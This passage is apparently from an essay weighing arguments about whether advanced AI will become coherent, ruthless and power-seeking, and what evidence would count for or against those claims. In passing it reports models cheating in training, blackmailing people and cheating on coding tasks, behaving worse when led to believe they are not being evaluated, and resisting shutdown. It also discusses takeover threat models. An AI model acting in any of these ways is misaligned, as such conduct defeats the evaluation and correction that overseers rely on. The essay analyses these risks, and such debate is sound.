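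Suppose a model has 200 strange behaviours, of which 5 percent are persistent and 2 percent are destructive, and the two properties are independent. The expected number that are both is 200 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.2. If greater coherence raised the persistent share to 25 percent, the expected number would be 1. More coherence makes this danger worse at every level, so the danger does not begin at a particular distance from the ideal. Developers can also reduce the number of strange behaviours. Amodei reports that when Claude cheated in training after being told not to, it concluded that it was a "bad person" and began to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude that cheating was allowed in those exercises.

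*On the Adolescence of Technology* (2026) replies that a model's psychological complexity is a way of coping with its limitations, and should disappear as those limitations do. Power is also useful to an agent with many goals, and even to one that cares mainly about virtue or duty. A reader's comment on the essay quotes Yudkowsky's answer that a superintelligence with a hundred goals behaves much like one with a single goal. If the value of each goal levels off at a different rate, nearly all resources go to whichever levels off most slowly.

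For example, suppose a machine values p paperclips and s staples at √p + 10 ln s, and each item takes one gram of metal. With 1,000 grams, it does best by making about 537 paperclips and 463 staples. With a million grams, it makes about 980,000 paperclips and 20,000 staples. Someone who had only watched it work with 1,000 grams would think it had balanced tastes.

This answers the complaint about a single goal well, but it assumes that the machine maximizes, which Amodei also disputes. A programming assistant might correctly predict that controlling the world's computers would help it finish a program, yet have no tendency to seek that control, because it was trained to write code rather than to raise the probability that the code exists by any available means. Defenders can reply that somebody else will build a more powerful system without such restraint. That may be true, but it is a prediction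 about competition between developers and doesn't follow from the nature of intelligence.

### Whether today's systems are a test

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) accepts that language models are not ruthless, but argues that this tells us little about artificial superintelligence (ASI). According to the essay, only two methods let an AI achieve impressive things in practice. It can imitate people, who are mostly not ruthless, or it can search for actions that bring about a desired result, which makes it ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent that. Language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, so their good behaviour is "no evidence either way" about systems that rely on search. It argues that imitation can't take an AI far beyond what humans already know, so developers will have to rely on search to reach superintelligence, either by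 changing language models or by inventing something else.

In the comments, the author proposes a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed virtual world. The test is whether they invent new sciences and technologies, as humans did with no outside help. The author predicts that today's kind of model would fail. The models would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep, and unless that choice depended on results, errors would build up until the system went wrong. If it did depend on results, the influence of human writing would fade over the centuries, leaving agents shaped by consequences alone.

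A reader objected that humans also choose ideas by their results, but their social instincts keep them from being ruthless. Models that imitate people might keep something like those instincts as they learn. The reader also noted that reinforcement learning makes up a growing part of language models' training. Imitation and search have since become harder to tell apart. Amodei wrote in January that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and they have since solved some famous ones. A defender of the essay can answer that a narrow search for proofs is as harmless as a ruthless chess program. Still, each field in which models go beyond human knowledge without becoming ruthless makes today's systems look more like a relevant test.

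Critics say that this way of answering evidence makes it impossible to show that the theory is wrong. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none that anyone can test on earlier ones. The paper doesn't demand an example of a hostile superintelligence. It compares suspicion of friendly AI models to suspicion of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but the idea is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

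Yudkowsky, in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024), had already answered a similar demand with a parable. A spokesperson for a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money, tells people to ignore theories and look at the record. Everyone who invested has received 144 percent of their money back after two years. The record is accurate, but a fraud would produce the same one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the fund is a fraud. They also think an honest fund would have had a 90 percent chance of paying out, and a fraudulent one a 95 percent chance. The payments should then raise their estimate of the chance of fraud only to 10.5 percent.

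The parable shows that good behaviour can be weak evidence. But the theory that a fund is a Ponzi scheme predicts that it will collapse when withdrawals exceed new deposits, and an auditor can check its accounts before then. The limiting-case defense lacks a comparable prediction, because its defenders have not specified how capable an AI must be before its behaviour changes.

They also can't count bad behaviour as evidence and ignore good behaviour. Barnett and colleagues note that Yudkowsky and Soares cite models blackmailing people and cheating on coding tasks as support for their theory. If such behaviour makes the theory more likely, its absence where the theory would lead people to expect it must make the theory at least slightly less likely.

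### Observations that would count against each side

Amodei says that an honest search for evidence of danger must also be able to find evidence of its absence. Several of these writers have said what they expect in enough detail to suggest what that evidence would be. Grace, for instance, explained how the world might look if each of her objections were correct. Under one of them, nobody would ever see an incoherent AI make itself more coherent, and training would never unexpectedly produce an agent.

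| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI systems lose their psychological complexity as their limitations disappear | Systems far better than people in many fields keep varied motives and pass up clear chances to gain power |
| Going far beyond human knowledge requires ruthlessness | Models in something like the sealed world invent new sciences and remain considerate |
| Strong coherence is unnatural | More training steadily makes systems more coherent, and researchers find one lasting goal inside them |
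| Useful AI can remain weakly goal-directed | Systems built for limited jobs start to look for new and strange ways to reach their goals |
| Persistent destructive behaviour is a growing risk | Such behaviour becomes rarer as models become more capable and coherent |
| Developers can fix problems as they appear | The same serious problem returns in more capable models after repeated repairs |

Some of these observations are hard to make reliably. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes recognize that it was in a test. When Anthropic's researchers altered a model's internal workings to make it believe it was not being evaluated, it behaved worse. A model that passes up a chance to gain power in a test may therefore do so only because it recognized the test. Looking inside models could help, as an audit helps with a suspicious fund.

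Defenders may also say that the decisive observation would come too late. One reader of DragonGod's post compared waiting for a strongly coherent AI to waiting for the first rocket to reach space before working out how to steer it, when people will have only one rocket. Barnett and colleagues instead expect a long middle period in which AI systems, like Microsoft today, can resist being shut down in some circumstances but can't take over the world. They think people can observe and correct problems during this period. They point out that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because developers released them, found faults and repaired them, though none of these models could have stopped their developers from making the repairs.
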